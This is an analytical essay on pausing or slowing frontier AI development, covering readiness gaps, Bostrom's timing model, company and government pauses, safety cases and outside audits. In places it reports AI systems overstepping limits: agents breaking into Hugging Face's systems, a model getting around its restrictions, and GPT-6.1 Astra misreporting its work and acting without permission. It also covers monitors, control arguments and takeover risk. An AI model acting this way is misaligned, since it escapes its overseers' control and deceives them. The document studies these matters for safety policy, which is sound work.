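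This dependence is dangerous if the helper has to be more capable than the systems developers already have adequate safety evidence for. Suppose they have that evidence for systems up to level 160 on some scale of capability. If those systems can help extend the evidence to level 165, developers can build at 165 and continue from there. But if the evidence for level 165 requires help from a system at level 170, they have to use a system they lack evidence for to learn how to make a weaker one safe. Nobody knows which case applies to a theory of generalisation.

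Confining the AI helper to a narrow use, such as writing mathematical proofs that a separate program checks, might avoid the problem. But a proof about how models generalise is only as good as its assumptions about real models. A proof checker can't test those assumptions, so people would have to judge them or trust another AI system to do so.

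## What a receding date means for a pause

People who think readiness is receding draw opposite conclusions about a pause. Some want developers to stop soon, because each new generation of systems goes further beyond what anyone can show to be safe. Others object that if readiness never arrives, pausing until it does would mean a permanent ban on superintelligence.

The better conclusion depends on why the date recedes. In the earlier model of a moving target, evidence of safety rises by 10 points a year and capability by 15. Readiness for the newest systems recedes in that model only because developers keep building more capable ones, so researchers would catch up if developers stopped. If alignment research has stalled, a pause would keep the gap from growing but couldn't close it, so a pause meant to last until developers are ready would never end.

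### Fixed pauses, conditional pauses and slowdowns

A pause can end on a set date or when developers meet a condition. Developers can also slow down permanently. Suppose the readiness gap is 10 points, and during a pause the evidence keeps rising by 10 points a year while capability stands still. The gap then closes in one year. If developers first carry on at the old speeds for three more years, the gap grows to 25 points and takes two and a half years to close, so each year of delay makes the pause six months longer.

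The policies also differ in what happens afterwards, and in what happens if alignment research makes no progress:

| Policy | Effect on a 10-point gap | Effect if alignment makes no progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for one year, then resume at 15 points a year | Closes after one year, but is back to 10 points two years later | The gap is still 10 points when development resumes |
| Stop until the gap closes | Closes after one year | The pause never ends |
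| Slow capability to 8 points a year for good | Closes after five years and stays closed | The gap grows by 8 points a year |

A fixed pause adds time once but doesn't change the two speeds. A lasting slowdown changes the speeds, but in this example developers spend five years building systems they aren't ready for. They could avoid both problems by stopping for a year and then going no faster than the evidence supports.

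A conditional pause might continue even after researchers have met its condition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. When each launch date comes, people think "not today". The people in charge may also always be neither old nor ill, and so have time to wait. Competition would probably prevent endless delay, so Bostrom worries about it more when one company or international body controls the timing.

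### What extra time is worth

Alignment may depend on a discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, rather than on steady progress. In that case, two extra years add about 10 percentage points to the chance of success if the yearly chance is 5% (1 − 0.95²), and 51 points if it is 30% (1 − 0.7²).

Those figures assume that researchers would otherwise have no time at all. If they would have had some anyway, the extra two years add less:

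| Time available without a pause | Points added by two more years, at 5% a year | Points added by two more years, at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 51 |
| Three years | 8 | 17 |
| Ten years | 6 | 1 |

If researchers have ten years and a 30% chance of success each year, they have probably succeeded before the extra time begins. At 5% a year, the extra time adds little in any row, but it is nearly as useful late as early.

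A pause that lasts until success would average a little over three years at the 30% annual rate and 20 years at the 5% rate.

Nobody knows how fast alignment research is progressing, and a pause could change its pace. Progress might speed up if developers moved chips and staff from training new models to alignment, or slow down if alignment researchers ran short of new things to study. The case for a pause therefore depends on a forecast of how fast alignment would progress during it, and today's pace is only a rough guide.

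### Calls to stop and calls to slow down

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a conditional pause on superintelligence only. More than 50,000 people had endorsed it when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their 2025 book. As Bostrom summarises it, they want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date.

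Even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Bostrom notes that they suggest using genetic engineering to create exceptionally intelligent people who could help the world through the transition. If a 5% yearly chance is too low to wait for, smarter researchers might raise it.

People inside the AI companies have mostly asked for something milder. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, some of them chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Reece (2026) quotes its argument that society may need "the option to buy time". As The Decoder's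 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It leaves open when to use those tools, so people who disagree about the rate of alignment progress could all sign it.

Anthropic's chief executive was more specific in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment (Amodei, 2026). He was reacting to the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors and to the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outsiders confirming that they have,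 but he doesn't want training to halt.

Pachocki also favours slowing down where necessary. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a year or two is far too little, and that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. The arithmetic above supports him on that point, since reaching a 90% chance of success takes more than six years if the yearly chance is 30%, and about 45 years if it is 5%. But Amodei claims only that a year or two would reduce the risk, and partial progress can do that.

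Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He first said Amodei's proposal amounted to slowing from 90 km/h to about 50, when the driver needs to stop. After Amodei gave more specific plans in November, Häggström said he should have written 85 instead of 50. Slowing down would help only if the driver could use the extra time to find out where the edge is.

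The US government has refused to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". By Alberto's account, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

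A delay also postpones whatever good superintelligence could do. Bostrom argues that long delays would therefore leave most people now alive worse off. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting for a better surgeon makes the operation safer, but the patient may die first.

His model counts only people who already exist. Without superintelligence, they live another 40 years on average. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives a longer expected life if

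(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the risk of catastrophe. This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

He then lets people choose when to launch, with safety work removing a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Take a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year. Waiting one year cuts it to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. But in the model about 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year. They would have had an 80% chance of surviving a launch, so waiting costs about 2 points as well. The best delay comes from the formula

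t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model says to launch immediately. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Best delay at 20% risk | At 50% risk | At 80% risk | At 50% risk, with future years discounted |
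|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

Very fast and very slow progress on alignment both favour an early launch. When progress is fast, a short wait removes most of the risk, and when it is very slow, people die while waiting for almost no improvement. So if the readiness date recedes because alignment has stalled, the best choice under the basic model is to launch at once, even at an 80% risk of killing everyone.

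That result is sensitive to the discount rate. The last column discounts each future year of life by 3%, so a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. Most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing, and if the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. At a 50% risk with no safety progress, the advice changes from launching immediately to never launching.

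The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The model has 2.5% dying each year because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are young enough to survive the next decade. If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, the best delay at 20% risk and 10% progress would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. The correct delay is somewhat shorter because the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

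Leaving out future generations matters even more. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of ending humanity each year, and a successful launch would remove them. Launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk, and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. Launching now is best under the basic model, but a delay of nearly 80 years would maximise humanity's chance of survival.

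Häggström regards Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. But Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a reply in the paper's comments, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance.

In a more elaborate version, the rate of safety progress varies. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. In his scenarios, the risk nearly halves in the first 16 months. Often the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

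However, the burst of progress is an assumption. Leike and Hubinger expect alignment to become harder as people lose the ability to follow what models do, and this could happen at about the same stage as the burst. If so, developers should pause earlier, while people can still check the results.

### If rivals carry on

A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem among American AI companies. All of them might be better off if everyone slowed down, but any company that slows alone loses ground. Pachocki describes the same pressure at OpenAI, which focuses its research on AI that improves itself because he believes nothing else would keep the company at the frontier. He doesn't claim that greatly accelerating this research is the right collective choice.

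One reply is that the leader can pause until a rival catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and can't easily become permanent. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead. In the model above, a four-month pause closes about three points of the 10-point gap.

Another reply is that a company can improve its rivals by example. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that its best practices are still inadequate.

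Agreements would provide more time, but each company would have to know that the others were complying. Amodei therefore starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company and have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The third step would be talks with authoritarian governments.

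Amodei also insists that China must not overtake the United States, so he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions could lengthen the American lead and so allow more time for a pause, but they could also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

Lifland would start with a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree partly about how much time is necessary. A lead of several months might almost cover Amodei's extra year if it grew a little, but not the many years that Lifland wants.

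A more limited deal might be possible. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a set period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. He warns that some parties to any agreement may cheat or accuse each other of cheating.

### Other objections to delay

Even if everyone stops training more capable models, chips and algorithms may keep improving, and developers could use those improvements to catch up very quickly when the pause ends. Suppose capability stands still for two years while the evidence of safety rises by 20 points. The 10-point gap becomes a 10-point surplus. If capability then jumps by the 30 points it missed, the gap is 20 points, the same as it would have been without a pause. If capability recovers only half of the missed progress, the gap is 5 points.

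Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban also covers computing infrastructure and research into algorithms, which would leave much less to catch up on. But it would be harder to enforce, and Bostrom worries that the necessary system of control could push the world towards totalitarian government. Capping the pace after the pause might avoid the jump with less intrusion, but the cap would also have to be enforced.

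Alignment researchers may also need stronger models than they have. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to a significant degree, so he says studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

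If he is right, researchers have plenty to do during a pause. But in 2029 someone could say that the models of 2026 were too primitive to learn much from, and the right time to pause would then recede along with readiness. Pausing too early could also be a mistake. Bostrom warns that if people see an early pause achieve nothing, they may refuse a later one that would have helped.

A lack of stronger models would slow progress on alignment but might not stop it. If the evidence rose by 4 points a year during a pause instead of 10, a 10-point gap would take two and a half years to close. The pause would have no end only if progress stopped completely.

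Defence is a further reason not to wait. Pachocki expects defenders to need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection. But defenders would keep their existing models during a pause in training, and he says there is currently a narrow window for using the best of them to secure critical systems. If every developer paused, attackers would also be limited to existing models, so the need for defence is a better argument against one developer pausing alone than against all of them pausing together.

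### The companies' own pauses in 2026

AI companies held back models several times in 2026. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter. OpenAI paused its staff's access to the long-running model that had got around its restrictions while it strengthened the safeguards.

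Governments caused some of the delays. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. So a government that rejects a general slowdown can still delay particular models when it sees a security threat.

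These measures mostly affected who could use a finished model. Anthropic also delayed training its next model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. It was still under way in early December, and he said Anthropic would extend it if safety and security weren't satisfactory by January.

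This pause has a minimum length and a condition, but Anthropic decides whether it has met the condition. At 10 points a year, six weeks would add just over one point to the evidence of safety. The only result with a published figure, the 18,000 fixes, concerns security. Better security makes it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to escape, but the number of fixes doesn't show whether the next model will be better aligned.

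Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the October filing for its stock market listing. Since a false statement there could have legal consequences, the newsletter's view is that the company did postpone something. Evaluators inside the company could check such claims in future.

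Anthropic also announced a recurring pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes principles for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days as an experiment, and may lengthen the period. Research on alignment and security is exempt, so alignment researchers get to use each new model before capability researchers do. This exemption partly answers the objection that alignment researchers need stronger models, although Anthropic decides which research counts as alignment or security and which counts as capabilities.

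Häggström calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits would then total 12 weeks at 14 days each, or one to one and a half years at 60 to 90 days each, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. In practice the delay under either rule would be shorter than its total, because capability researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

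## Setting conditions instead of dates

How long a pause should last depends on how fast alignment research will progress, which nobody can forecast well. Developers could avoid the need for a forecast by waiting to train or release the next system until they can show that it is safe enough, whether that takes two months or ten years.

In the earlier model of the readiness gap, a strict condition would slow capability growth from 15 points a year to 10, the same rate as the evidence, and the gap would stop growing. Slow alignment research would then delay new AI systems rather than leave people with systems that nobody can vouch for.

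### How a safety case works

Developers can use a safety case to present their evidence that a system is "safe enough". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses that phrase to mean that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. A system can meet this standard in a particular use even if nobody has solved alignment.

Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model for programming on a network with no internet connection. In its safety case, the company might claim that over 100,000 tasks there is at most a 1% chance that the model does something unauthorised to outside systems. It could argue that the model attempts this in one task in 10,000, that the closed network stops 99% of attempts, and that a monitor catches 90% of the rest. Over 100,000 tasks, that gives an average of ten attempts and 0.01 successful attempts. The company would need evidence for each number, such as tests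 of the model and a record of how often experts managed to break out of the network. It would also state that the case covers only this version of the model, used for programming without internet access.

The model in this example isn't fully aligned, but the claim still holds. If the company connects the model to the internet, the monitor is the only safeguard left, and the chance of at least one successful attempt rises from 1% to 63%.

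Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the developer has to answer for things it can't control. The engineers also specify the conditions in which people will use the system, usually considering intended use rather than attacks.

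These steps are harder for advanced AI. An aircraft can't redraw its own boundary, but OpenAI's agents effectively did so when they got into Hugging Face's systems. A model that works around its restrictions is also more like an attacker than a faulty part. Long argues that engineers who apply their usual methods to such systems immediately run into unsolved scientific problems about how agents work.

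The argument in a safety case also has to change as models become more capable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the simplest argument, but it fails once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Control can work even for a misaligned model, as long as the model can't defeat the safeguards. Once it can, developers need evidence of alignment, either in the model itself or in the AI advisers. Setting conditions therefore postpones the need for alignment research but doesn't remove it.

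### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for dangerous capabilities. The company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a system with "High" capability, and also during development if the system has "Critical" capability.

In September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI extended the idea to training in general. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

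According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise tests, with limits beyond which a run can't continue. Developers should also use partly trained models to look for ways out of the closed environments, and set up monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines don't cover the use of finished models, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

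In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that approval comes from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management.

Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause. Earlier versions defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, and the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since otherwise it might fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry but didn't lower any it already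 had.

The policy replaces an automatic pause with published Risk Reports, some external review and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, more flexible responses. Anthropic can also revise the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect less than five months after version 3.0.

### Who checks the companies

Outsiders have begun to check some of this evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims:

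- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

These claims make up much of a safety case, and each is specific enough for Apollo to find it false. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

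| Condition or check | Who judges | Evidence | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Three senior OpenAI managers | Data reviews, alignment tests, attempts to escape, monitoring | OpenAI pauses the run or rolls it back |
| Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 | Anthropic | The model's capability level and the safeguards in place | Anthropic had committed to pausing |
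| Anthropic's policy since version 3.0 | Anthropic, with some external review | Risk Reports | Anthropic decides how to respond |
| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI | Apollo | Models, training data, monitoring records, discussions with staff | Apollo publishes its findings |

OpenAI says the assessments fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that fails an audit decides what to do next.

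Laws such as Illinois SB 315 make audits mandatory, but an audit requirement does not by itself force anyone to stop after a bad report. How much such a law achieves depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see, and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September because the model had failed internal tests. It was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

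Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was also less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

OpenAI set the condition, ran the tests and judged the results, and it still gave up a major release weeks before the planned date. A condition can therefore restrain a company even without outside enforcement. But Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to give up the release. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked but that endangered everyone else.

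Shelving the release didn't end work on the model either. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier in September. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and carried it out anyway. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have recognised the simulation. But the results show the weakness of judging a model by whether it is worse than its predecessor, which may not have been safe enough.

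The decision didn't bind rivals. thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its own larger models until the end of the year unless someone caught up, but Anthropic continued its releases in November.

### How conditions can fail

A condition is only as good as the measure behind it. Around the start of December, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they would set the thresholds using perplexity, among other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

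perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if one is far better at breaking into computers when given time to reason. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

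Altman and Brockman would focus the first threshold on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so a strict condition could soon halt development, and the company would be under pressure to relax it.

Anthropic has already relaxed a condition under pressure. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in its press statement, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. A participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Yet Anthropic postponed its next large training run that November though no pledge required it, so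 a policy's wording is an imperfect guide to what a company will do.

A strict condition may also be impossible to meet. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgements while companies press them to let development continue. Dangerous models would then go ahead "with a stamp of approval". If auditors refused to approve them, the pause might last so long that an adversary built powerful AI first.

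Westover also thinks blocking dangerous releases comes too late. Someone could steal a model, or the methods for making it, before anyone applies for permission to release it. Companies might also avoid running risky tests if a bad result could stop their work, and the public would then know less about what AI can do.

Conditions on training avoid part of this problem, but they still require the company to forecast, before a run begins, what the model will be able to do by the end. Checks during the run help because each forecast then has to hold only until the next check. Forecasting capabilities a few weeks ahead is much easier than predicting when alignment will be solved.

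David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks the main problem is AI firms' culture rather than rules. After leaving the company, he wrote in October that the firms aren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wants them to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. A company that rushes from launch to launch could complete every document in a safety case without giving anyone time to look for what is missing.

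### Auditors, legal bars and the burden of proof

Independent auditors would make it harder for companies to grade themselves generously. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, but they would then be founding the organisation that sets their own standards. Government bodies could be more independent, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to contribute to best practice and isn't seeking to impose requirements. Auditors also still have to rely on the available measures, and a model that recognises tests can mislead an independent auditor as well as its developer.

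A mandatory bar would deal more directly with the pressure from rivals. Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pledge was that others hadn't made the same one, and that argument would be much weaker if the law held every competitor to the same standard. A national law would still leave foreign competitors free to continue.

The law could also put the burden of proof on developers. An example with invented numbers shows what this changes. Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous, and tests give a clear and correct answer for some of them:

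| Models with a clear test result | Dangerous models that go ahead if the auditor must prove danger | Safe models held back if the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 | 40 |
| One in ten | 18 | 72 |

If developers have to prove safety, no dangerous model goes ahead in either case. As the evidence gets worse, this requirement protects people more but also holds back more safe models.

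Westover thinks there is already enough evidence that full speed is unsafe. As a stopgap, he would prefer rules that don't require anyone to judge a safety case, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they use for that research. An inspector could apply a six-month rule without knowing anything about alignment. But a company that had really made its model safe would have to wait as long as one that hadn't tried, however good its evidence. Westover wants to use the time to develop a proper science of risk assessment.

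### Shifting effort instead of waiting

A condition can stop developers, but someone still has to do the alignment research that lets them continue. In the model above, a company held to 10 points of capability a year could return to 15 if it moved enough staff and chips to alignment for the evidence to keep pace. A binding condition therefore gives a company a commercial reason to pay for alignment research. It also gives the company a reason to exaggerate its evidence, so the choice of who judges that evidence matters a great deal.

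Greenblatt's view that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try is the strongest argument for shifting effort now. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the chance of an AI takeover under five levels of effort. His 7% figure applies only to Plan A, the major international effort. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company, with limited computing power, tries to get useful safety research out of AI systems and prepare to hand the work over to them. He puts the risk at 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

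If those figures are right, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. That benefit doesn't depend on knowing when alignment will be solved. But the figures are one researcher's judgement, and they don't isolate the effect of effort, because an international effort might reduce the risk partly by giving researchers more time. Greenblatt himself would concentrate on Plans C and D, which depend mainly on the staff and leaders of AI companies.
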